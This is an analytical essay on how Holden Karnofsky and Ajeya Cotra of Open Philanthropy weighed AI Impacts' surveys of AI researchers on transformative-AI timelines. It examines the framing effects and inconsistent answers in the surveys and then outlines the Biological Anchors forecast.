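# Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy on how much weight surveys of AI researchers deserve

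## What did Karnofsky and Cotra say about surveys of AI researchers?

Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, where they tried to estimate when artificial intelligence might transform the world. Several teams had already asked AI researchers for such a date. The headline date from the largest survey of the 2010s was close to the ones Karnofsky and Cotra reached by other means, but they gave it little weight, mainly because researchers' answers changed by decades when the question was worded differently.

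Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it says it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky was its co-chief executive in 2021, and Cotra was a senior research analyst there in 2022.

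A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can help a funder choose between causes. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that without that belief, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but he would not have ranked it so high. The claim needed defending at the time, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, later noted that he spent 8,500 words on it. A later post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, charges that Open Philanthropy held bad timelines and let them control its funding.

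### The terms and the survey

In 2016 Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He kept the term broad so that a system could qualify by greatly speeding up science, even if it lacked many human abilities. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), he shortened the definition to AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He focused there on one route to transformative AI, which he called PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"). By this he meant AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology.

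In an October 2022 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra gave transformative AI a measurable definition, as AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. She took the factor from the industrial revolution, which on her rough figures raised growth from 0.1% a year to 1%. Today's economy grows at 2–3% a year, so a tenfold increase would bring growth to 20–30%. Her definition concerns what the systems could do if their makers sold them freely wherever they were profitable, so a government that kept them for military use might have transformative AI without faster economic growth.

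The survey at issue is the first in the AI Impacts series, which Katja Grace leads. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The team kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes, offered payment, and left the topic out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about it. They found that respondents differed only slightly from a sample of non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin.

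No participant saw every question. Most answered one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The full question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, included instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labor, the point when every occupation could be fully automated. The team also asked some participants for the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the probability 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. The versions were assigned at random, so a large gap between them should come from the question and not from differences between the participants.

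Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average probability of HLMI reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45, or about 2061. For full automation of labor, it reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky compared the HLMI result with his own forecast. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique from a competition for finding faults in influential arguments, confirms his reading of the curve, getting nearly the same figures from the published graph.

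| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own forecast of transformative AI | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |
| Survey answers on HLMI, as Karnofsky read them | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| The same answers, as the critique's authors read them | 25% | 49% | 69% |

The rows in the table do not refer to quite the same event. HLMI covers every task, including the scientific ones, so anything that meets the survey's definition should also count as PASTA, but PASTA might come first. Karnofsky wrote in a footnote that the survey figures should therefore be underestimates for PASTA, but that he did not consider this a major issue. The critique asked him to justify dismissing the difference, because a large gap between the two events would make the match in the table partly a coincidence.

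### From 2015 to 2022

Open Philanthropy had doubts about surveys before this one existed. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher there, reviewed the earlier ones in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015). He found only one that had polled mainstream AI scientists chosen by an objective rule. It polled the 100 most cited, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI, on a looser definition, by 2050. Muehlhauser concluded that people knew "very little" about when HLMI would arrive. He still thought the surveys were somewhat informative, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, and they had not. He wanted someone to repeat the poll every three to five years.

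Karnofsky was harsher in May 2016. He had "major reservations" about every survey so far, mainly because respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts that anyone could investigate. He also thought the results might be biased in either direction. People enthusiastic about AI might be more likely to respond and to give early dates, while people extrapolating from past progress might give late dates because they overlooked how fast money and talent were entering the field. He published this on 6 May, three days after Grace's team began collecting answers, so his suspicion of off-the-cuff answers predated the inconsistencies he later cited to support it.

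Cotra described those inconsistencies in "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors", or Bio Anchors, a report that derives dates from the computation needed to train an AI comparable to a human brain. She released it as a draft in September 2020. In her covering post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In the passage on the survey, which Karnofsky reproduced in a footnote the next year, she pointed out that respondents put full automation of labor almost 80 years after HLMI, although it should follow quickly from HLMI. They also put the automation of AI research decades after HLMI, although AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI includes. Cotra called this a clear inconsistency. In the lines Karnofsky quoted, she did not say what it showed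 about the respondents.

In the 2021 post with that footnote, Karnofsky called the work of Grace and colleagues the best survey of its kind, but wrote that the later dates implied "(to me)" that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions". He concluded more mildly that the survey was consistent with his own probabilities, "though potentially not very informative". In *AI Timelines*, later in the same series, he softened the criticism to "some signs" that researchers were not thinking too hard.

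By October 2022 Cotra was making this criticism herself, and more firmly. An interviewer asked her about the second AI Impacts survey, of some 700 researchers, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059. She replied that there was "clear evidence" that people had not thought very hard about the question, since they gave later dates for particular tasks, such as machine learning research, than for human-level AI. But she qualified this in ways that Karnofsky's posts do not. She said that consistency is difficult and that the different questions had gone to overlapping but different sets of people. She also believed that researchers pick up intuitions at work that do bear on the date. She objected to a format in which people "just thought about the question and gave an answer".

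Open Philanthropy's opinion of surveys hardly changed over those seven years, though it gained better evidence for that opinion. It came to think much more highly of forecasts that compare computers with the brain. Muehlhauser put very little weight on such forecasts in 2015, but in 2021 Karnofsky called Bio Anchors, a much more elaborate forecast of this kind, the one he found most informative. Open Philanthropy also continued to support surveys. Grace and colleagues thank it for supporting the 2016 work, and Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists a later grant of $345,000 to AI Impacts for another round.

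### One survey, two uses

Although Karnofsky learned little about the date from the survey, in *AI Timelines* he used it to defend his own date against the charge of defying the experts. He expected readers to ask why, if his argument was sound, experts were not already saying the same. He answered that his claims "do not contradict any particular expert consensus", noting that his probabilities were not far from those of AI researchers.

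Much of this is defensible, because even hasty answers are evidence of what researchers believe, and so of whether a consensus exists. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended an AI Impacts survey on similar grounds. He said that nobody had claimed the respondents were experts on AI risk, but that with trillions of dollars at stake in policy, it was worth the cost to find out what people in the field think. The unstable answers also help Karnofsky's case. Changing the wording shifts the researchers' typical date by most of a century, so they have no settled view for him to contradict.

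Karnofsky also remarked that researchers roughly agree with him. They do on the HLMI question, but those asked about full automation of labor gave even odds only by about 2138, far later than his 2060. His forecast of "more than 10%" by 2036 is closer to their answers, because even on the full-automation question the average answer reached 10% after 20 years, which is 2036. That puts his forecast at the edge of what both groups said. Forecasts of this kind had also guided Open Philanthropy's priorities since 2016. Karnofsky told his readers, in the same table, that differently phrased questions had produced much later estimates.

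Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that, despite his reservations about the surveys, he would have been thinking "quite differently" if they had put the 10% date much later. But if a late answer would have lowered his probability, an early one has to raise it, because a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. The rise can be very small. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, is 90% sure that a survey will broadly agree, and would drop to 30% if it did not. Agreement then raises their probability to (0.50 − 0.10 × 0.30) ÷ 0.90, or about 52%. On numbers like these, a survey that agrees can be "not very informative" even though disagreement would have mattered a lot. But Karnofsky could not consistently hold that careless answers would have weakened his view if they were late and yet give it no support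 when they are early. He never said how much weight he gave the survey. The critique found his forecast reasonable given its sources, but objected that he had not explained how much weight each source in his table received.

The survey's agreement with his forecast also mattered more to Karnofsky's case than his verdict on the survey suggests. Only three of the sources in his table gave probabilities by year that the critique could compare with his, and Open Philanthropy had produced the other two. Karnofsky disclosed that many of the reports were in-house, but without the survey he would have had no outside number to compare with them. That number was not wholly independent either. Muehlhauser had already suspected in 2015 that well-known extrapolations of computing power had shaped what experts told pollsters. If so, some agreement between surveys and computation-based forecasts was to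 be expected.

### Building AI and forecasting it

Karnofsky made a separate argument that would apply even if a survey's answers were perfectly consistent. Relying only on AI researchers for these dates, he wrote, would be like relying on solar energy companies, or on oil companies, to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. They have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different activity from building the technology. The reports he drew on required knowledge of neuroscience, animal behaviour, growth economics, history and the philosophy of probability, and no single job or degree covers all of these. Cotra repeated the comparison in 2022, remembering it as his joke about the heads of oil companies.

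The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini reached a similar view. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend largely on beliefs that technical knowledge cannot settle, such as how technology develops over the long run and what time frame a prediction should cover. They want a broader definition of expertise in these debates. They also hold that people who expect a transformation carry a heavy burden of argument, which applies to Open Philanthropy as much as to any AI laboratory.

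The comparison with energy companies is weaker than it looks. People discount an oil company's climate forecast partly because they can consult climatologists instead. As Karnofsky himself stressed, there was no such group for AI, so the comparison gives a reason to look beyond AI researchers but doesn't show that anyone else would do better. Grace and colleagues had also considered why experts should be able to foresee progress. They acknowledged a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but they made two points in experts' favour. Long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular, which researchers could use in their predictions, and averaging many people's guesses improves accuracy. These points suggest that researchers could make useful forecasts, but not whether they did so in a survey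 that took 12 minutes.

In her interview, Cotra described a contest, begun in 2021, in which the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of when AI systems would reach 50% on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark. The forecasts centered on about 2026, but AI systems got there in 2022. She cited this to show that machine learning researchers had recently underestimated progress, and she said the professional forecasters in the contest badly underestimated it too. If forecasting is a separate skill, it did not help much here, though two benchmarks over a few years are weak evidence about forecasts that span decades.

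Open Philanthropy's staff had no record of such forecasts either. Karnofsky conceded that he had no "clearly relevant track record" on similar topics and that outsiders would find his forecasts hard to evaluate. But he could offer reasoning that others could inspect. Machine learning researchers had reviewed Bio Anchors and economists had reviewed the report on explosive growth, whereas survey respondents gave only a number. Such review makes errors easier to find, but it does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced the forecast date. Muehlhauser had noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one piece of their model, their overall estimate rarely moved, and he wondered whether the same was true of him.

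Karnofsky still relied on AI researchers in practice. His 2016 estimate drew on long discussions with three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and an unrepresentative sample. He wrote that he trusted them because, after a lot of interaction, he judged them to be among the stronger researchers in their fields, well connected to other researchers and thoughtful about what AI finds hard. They had also spent several months on a document listing the open problems in AI, and he thought it was difficult to find people with such knowledge who were also willing to do slow, speculative work. His approach is more consistent with Cotra's complaint about the survey format than with the comparison to oil companies, because skill in building AI was part of what he looked for in an adviser, along with a willingness to work through the question at length.

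### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky accepted that there was no expert consensus for or against his dates. He imagined a sceptic who would wait for a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts, like climate science, and he gave three reasons for not waiting. One was that there might be too little time. He compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the growth in infections was already a reason to expect something big. This reason depends on the forecast itself, since waiting is risky only if transformative AI has a fair chance of arriving soon.

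He also thought that publicity was the best way to find out whether he was wrong. When he and his colleagues first took their ideas to AI researchers and economists, they could not state the ideas precisely enough for anyone to refute, so they wrote the technical reports and commissioned reviews. If people who found the subject too silly to engage with had devastating objections, he expected them to come forward once the hypothesis was better known. His last reason was that someone who always insists on a robust consensus can never be among the first to notice an important problem. Karnofsky addressed this argument to people who had already looked for a flaw as hard as they practically could, and he accepted that acting on it carried some risk of self-delusion.

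## Do inconsistent answers show that researchers had not thought carefully?

Karnofsky got from inconsistent answers to careless respondents in half a sentence, and Cotra did so almost as quickly in her interview. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Researchers' answers to closely related questions differ by decades.
2. Those questions are equivalent, or the answer to one limits the answer to another.
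3. People who had thought carefully would not differ so much.
4. The respondents therefore had not thought carefully.
5. Their dates therefore carry little information about when the technology will arrive.

The gaps between answers are real, and for at least some of the questions, the answer to one limits the answer to another. The case that these gaps show careless thinking is weaker, because wording may also sway people who have thought hard and remain very unsure. But other evidence in the surveys supports a milder conclusion, that most respondents had no worked-out forecast to report.

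### The size of the gaps

Cotra took her figures from the 2016 survey, where the median date was about 2061 for HLMI, 2138 for full automation of labor and 2104 for automation of AI research. AI Impacts has since repeated the questions almost word for word. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports on the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 round, which had 2,778. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 round is the latest with published forecast dates.

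| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation | 50% chance of full automation | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates come from the preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). (The journal version gives 2136, not 2138, for full automation in 2016.) Only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016, so the gap that year could have been due to chance. In 2023, 774 people answered it, and the gap was nearly as large.

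The HLMI answers themselves show a smaller gap, between participants who gave years and participants who gave probabilities. In 2016 the median participant who gave years expected a 50% chance of HLMI after 40 years, while the median participant who gave probabilities put the chance after 40 years at 30%. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away when participants gave years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. They report that asking for years made forecasts 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient, −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years, implies about 43%.

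The size of a gap also depends on how the answers are summarised. The 43 years between HLMI and AI research come from averaging everyone's probability curves, which lets people with very late dates shift the result a lot. In the medians that AI Impacts published, participants who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away and a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher 50 years away, which is still in the wrong order, but by ten years.

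### Whether the questions limit each other

The clearest inconsistency is between answers to the two question formats. Someone who says HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years has already answered the question of how likely it is by then, and Grace and colleagues called the formats "logically equivalent" in 2017.

The logic is nearly as tight for AI research. HLMI covers every task, so it cannot arrive before machines can do AI research. Let H(t) be one person's probability that HLMI has arrived by year t, and A(t) the same person's probability that machines can do AI research by then. Consistency requires H(t) ≤ A(t) in every year. If that holds for each person, it also holds for the group's averages, so the average for HLMI cannot reach 50% before the average for AI research does. In the 2016 survey, it reached 50% about 43 years earlier than the average for AI research.

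Full automation of labor is harder to interpret. An occupation counts as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation requires this of every occupation. AI Impacts reasoned that occupations are a subset of tasks, so HLMI logically cannot come before full automation. Cotra claimed only that full automation should follow soon after HLMI. Her claim is safer, because having a machine for each of a surgeon's tasks does not obviously mean having one that can do the whole job. A strict reader would reply that combining the tasks is itself a task, but a respondent with only a few minutes might not read the definition so strictly.

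The exact definition of HLMI matters here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still cites the 69-year gap as a weakness of surveys, but it wrongly defines HLMI as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Under that definition the answers would not contradict each other, since machines could be able to do most professions decades before they could do all of them.

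Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible causes. One is that respondents might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". This would explain why full automation came later than HLMI, but it does little to explain the answers about AI research, which involves little physical work. It also fits badly with the 2023 survey, in which participants named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers (91) fell under computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences (77).

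Another possible explanation is that only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those asked about occupations may have allowed for a war or a collapse. But in 2016 respondents gave, on average, about a 20% chance of HLMI by 2036 and a 10% chance of full automation. For disruption alone to halve the figure, they would have had to see about a 50% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent automation within 20 years. That seems far too high for disruption to be the main explanation.

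Respondents may also have given the date when they expected employers to replace people, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". This could also explain the late dates for AI research. In that case, respondents would have missed an instruction rather than held contradictory beliefs.

The last possible explanation is the order of the questions. Participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they gave one for full automation. The 2104 and 2138 dates therefore came from people answering the same series of questions, and within that series the two dates are in a sensible order. Cotra presented two inconsistencies, but both seem to be the result of the occupation questions producing late dates throughout.

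When the survey described research as a task, most of the conflict disappeared. In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to carry out a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference in 19 years, five years before HLMI. Of the 39 tasks in that round, they expected only solving a long-standing problem in mathematics to come after HLMI, by three years. In 2016 they expected the slowest task, proving publishable theorems, about two years before HLMI. These results are far from a 43-year contradiction, but the margins are still suspiciously thin, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including whichever turns out to be slowest, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

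### Groups and individuals

Different people answered the different questions, as Cotra conceded, so the gaps do not show that any particular person gave contradictory answers. But respondents were assigned to questions at random, which makes the groups comparable. If everyone would have answered both questions consistently, the averages would have been consistent too, apart from sampling error. At least some respondents must have been ready to give incompatible answers, or must have understood the questions differently.

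The published averages don't show how many researchers would give different dates depending on the question. A minority whose dates move by centuries could shift the average as much as a majority whose dates move by decades. The HLMI respondents also didn't get to see the occupation questions and revise their answers. Many might have noticed the conflict at once if they had seen both questions together, but the averages don't show which date they would then have changed.

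There is a little direct evidence about individuals. In 2023, 196 participants, about 7%, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, although an event can't become less likely to have happened by a later date. Some of them had probably misread the form, since seven gave figures that added up to 100%. Grace and colleagues treated the falling probabilities as errors and removed them. Zhang and colleagues discarded 12 sets of answers for the same reason.

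The 2016 medians may contain another contradiction. Participants who gave years put automation of the last occupation 100 years away and full automation of all occupations 90 years away, which is impossible if the same people answered both questions consistently. But the 2017 paper gives 100 years for full automation, so the difference may come only from data cleaning.

### Would careful people have been consistent?

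Karnofsky's inference depends most on the claim that inconsistent answers show a lack of careful thought, and neither he nor Cotra argued for it at length. A careful person can be very uncertain, and a small change in probability then means a large change in date. After 2060, the average HLMI curve from 2016 rose by only about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, someone who wavered between 50% and 60% could move their date by 20 years without having been careless.

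The format also affects answers to questions that aren't about advanced AI. AI Impacts saw the effect in most of the narrow tasks and occupations it asked about, and had seen it earlier among members of the public it recruited online. Grace and colleagues note that forecasting researchers had already documented the effect but had not settled which format gives more accurate answers. Because the effect is so general, it is poor evidence that AI researchers in particular were not trying.

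Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the occupation answers. Among participants who gave probabilities in 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a factor of a thousand. The median was 30% for HLMI within 40 years but only 3% for full automation within 50. With gaps this large, respondents must either have thought the two were different events or had no settled view of them.

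Carelessness should make answers to other questions inconsistent too, but the 2023 survey included four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. The medians may be this similar partly because 5% is a convenient number for "unlikely but possible". The four wordings were also more alike than tasks and occupations are. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very rare events.

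### How much thought respondents had given the question

In 2016, 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 33% said "a little" or "very little". In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing. A parallel question about social impacts defined "a lot" as having "thought enough to have my own views on the topic". That is a modest standard, but it means that many respondents had already thought about the subject.

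Karnofsky doubted how much effort respondents made on the day of the survey, which is different from how much they had thought beforehand. One could test his explanation by checking whether the gaps between answers shrink among people who had thought more about the subject. If they do, lack of thought is a likely cause, and if they don't, his explanation is doubtful. Anyone can try this for the 2023 survey, because Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online.

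In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 289 researchers when they expected HLMI and three narrower milestones. Researchers who expected the milestones early were no more likely to expect HLMI early. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on a view of how fast AI was improving, the two sets of dates would presumably be correlated. The test is crude, since several of the milestones were video games or household chores, but it bears more closely on individuals than the framing gaps do and supports Karnofsky better.

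The same survey used an easier definition of human-level AI. Machines had to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas the 2016 definition required them to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers when Zhang's team averaged them in the same way. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress between the surveys, which would have offset the easier definition. A simpler reading is that respondents were reacting to the general idea of human-level AI rather than the details of the definition.

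Zhang's team also recontacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier HLMI forecasts in the same format. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant overall. The change was significant among those who gave probabilities (p = 0.03) but not among those who gave years (p = 0.86). The comparison is mostly one of averages, so it doesn't prove that individual researchers hold stable views. If half the group had moved 30 years earlier and the other half 30 years later, the average might hardly have changed. With 49 people, the comparison could also have missed a real change.

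Researchers also seem not to know how much they disagree. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Yet more than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher, and 44% still thought so in 2023. Researchers who had discussed the question thoroughly with colleagues would probably have been more aware of the disagreement.

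Together, these findings make it likely that many respondents came up with a date on the spot. They do not show that respondents were careless, because a person can think about AI every working day without ever needing to estimate when all labor will be automated.

### What the dates are still worth

Katja Grace answered her critics in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*. Her team varied the wording on purpose, to test whether apparently unimportant choices affected the answers. They did, and the team kept all the versions in later rounds and pointed out the differences in its reports. She lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's serious limitations, and says the forecasts "should be treated as rough estimates". She thinks trustworthy quantitative models are better where they exist. Where they do not, governments still have to act on some guess about the future, and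 she would rather they used the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

This is a good defence of running the survey. A poll that used one wording would have looked more consistent only because nobody could have seen the problem. The argument does less to defend any particular date, and Grace hardly uses it that way. Grace and colleagues concede that if trivial changes in wording move the answers a lot, even the average answer to one question "is not an accurate guide". Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but if the wording biases everyone the same way, surveying more people doesn't remove the bias.

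One response is to combine the versions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives the task and occupation questions equal weight, and finds that the median expert in the combined pool thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of the experts put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%. This is a more honest summary than 2047 alone, but it takes a midpoint between two answers without any evidence that the truth lies between them.

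Karnofsky took only the later dates as a sign of careless thinking. Yet the people who gave them had first considered several particular jobs, which is closer to the step-by-step reasoning he had found missing from surveys in 2016. If more thought makes for better forecasts, there is some reason to prefer the occupation answers. A third method supports the earlier dates. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they joined it. Extending that progress at the same pace gave a median of 19 years in 2023, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But each respondent judged only one area, and AI that can do everything will not arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

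The early part of the curve depends less on wording, at least when measured in years. The dates for a 10% chance were 11 years apart in 2016 and 10 years apart in 2023, while the dates for a 50% chance were 77 and 69 years apart. For a funder who needs to know only whether there is a real chance within a couple of decades, the answer was the same under both versions of the question in both years. The probabilities still differ a good deal. In the latest survey, full automation reached 10% in 2037, when HLMI was already somewhere between 10% and 50%.

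Changes over time may be more informative than any single date, because bias from the wording should affect every round in much the same way. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date moved 48 years earlier. Even the HLMI question format that produced the later date in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the previous year's combined figure of 37. This is good evidence that opinion in the field had shifted after the release of ChatGPT, even if the dates themselves are unreliable. The changes over the previous six years are much harder to interpret, because from 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full automation date moved more than 25 years later.

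## What did they rely on instead, and does it escape the same objection?

Karnofsky and Cotra relied mainly on Bio Anchors, which estimates a date from the cost of computation. Cotra asked when an AI project could afford to train a single model with transformative effects, and used that year as a rough proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Her method avoids the survey's contradictory dates because every probability comes from one set of inputs. But several of those inputs are personal judgements, and people who studied the report closely still disagreed about them enough to move the date by decades.

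### From a brain to a date

Forecasters had compared computers with brains since at least the 1980s, usually predicting that human-level AI would arrive when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that these forecasts were too early because they underestimated the cost of finding the right program. In machine learning, that is the cost of training, and most of Bio Anchors is an attempt to estimate it.

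The estimate starts with the brain's computation, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a report. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic.) He reasoned that a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, that each one fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation, 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of work at human speed, mainly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. If the model had roughly the same ratio of computation to parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as existing neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

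She then estimated the cost of training with a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the FLOP for each second of work, and P is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of examples the model has to learn from, which she put at about 1,700 × P⁰·⁸ by extrapolating from existing models. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds the model must work on an example before anyone can tell whether it did well. H is about a second for a model that predicts the next word of a text, and ten minutes for one that learns only from whether it won a ten-minute video game.

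In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) called H her biggest source of uncertainty and found anything from one second to several years plausible. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take just as long to tell which of two models learns better. But people can also judge a model's work as it goes along or split a long task into short steps, which could make H much smaller.

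Cotra therefore divided H into three ranges. The middle one runs from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about nine hours (32,000 seconds). Multiplying the central values gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × (6.5 × 10¹⁴), or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of single values and got a lower median for this range, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so this training run would have cost around $300 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected the cost to fall and budgets to grow. Epoch AI, a research group that summarised the report in 2022, lists her main assumptions:

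- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

A rough calculation that ignores the limit on algorithmic progress shows how these assumptions produce a date. By 2045, the price of computing and the amount of it the algorithms need would each have halved ten times, which together would cut the cost about a millionfold, to $300 billion. One percent of the American economy was already more than $200 billion in 2020, so the training run would become affordable in the mid-2040s.

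### The anchors and their weights

Cotra repeated the exercise for six "anchors", each a different hypothesis about how much computation training would take with 2020 methods. The short, medium and long horizon anchors use the formula above with different values of H.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
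| Short horizon | H between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A long horizon, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | H between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

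For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The weighted result had a median of about 2050, with an 18% chance by 2036 and about 80% by 2100. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* sets Cotra's best guess beside the most extreme medians she found plausible, which were 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones. She thought someone could defend any probability from about 2% to about 45% for 2036.

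In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of Bio Anchors, Karnofsky wrote that he found Bio Anchors more informative than anything else because it was almost the only method he knew that used objective facts where it could and explicit assumptions elsewhere. This let people dispute each assumption and eventually test it. The main alternative was to judge how impressive AI was becoming and extend the trend. Cotra had heard people do this and get answers ranging from a couple of years to a thousand, depending on what they counted as progress.

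Karnofsky was also encouraged that the framework fitted what AI could already do. By its measure, large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3, the largest language model he knew of, was a bit smaller than a mouse's. He still trusted Bio Anchors less than models of the climate or of the spread of COVID-19, because it was complicated, new and full of uncertain estimates.

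### The rest of Karnofsky's table

The other reports in Karnofsky's table mostly address whether a forecast like Cotra's is too strange to believe. In another post, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he treated them as ways of setting the burden of proof.

Tom Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* uses almost no information about AI except how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not succeeded. It builds on the classic puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson's best guesses for AI that can do virtually any cognitive task were 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The choice of rule matters a good deal. Laplace's original rule, counting one attempt a year since 1956, would give about 20% by 2036, but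 it also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson rejected such aggressive assumptions about the early years in a discussion of the report.

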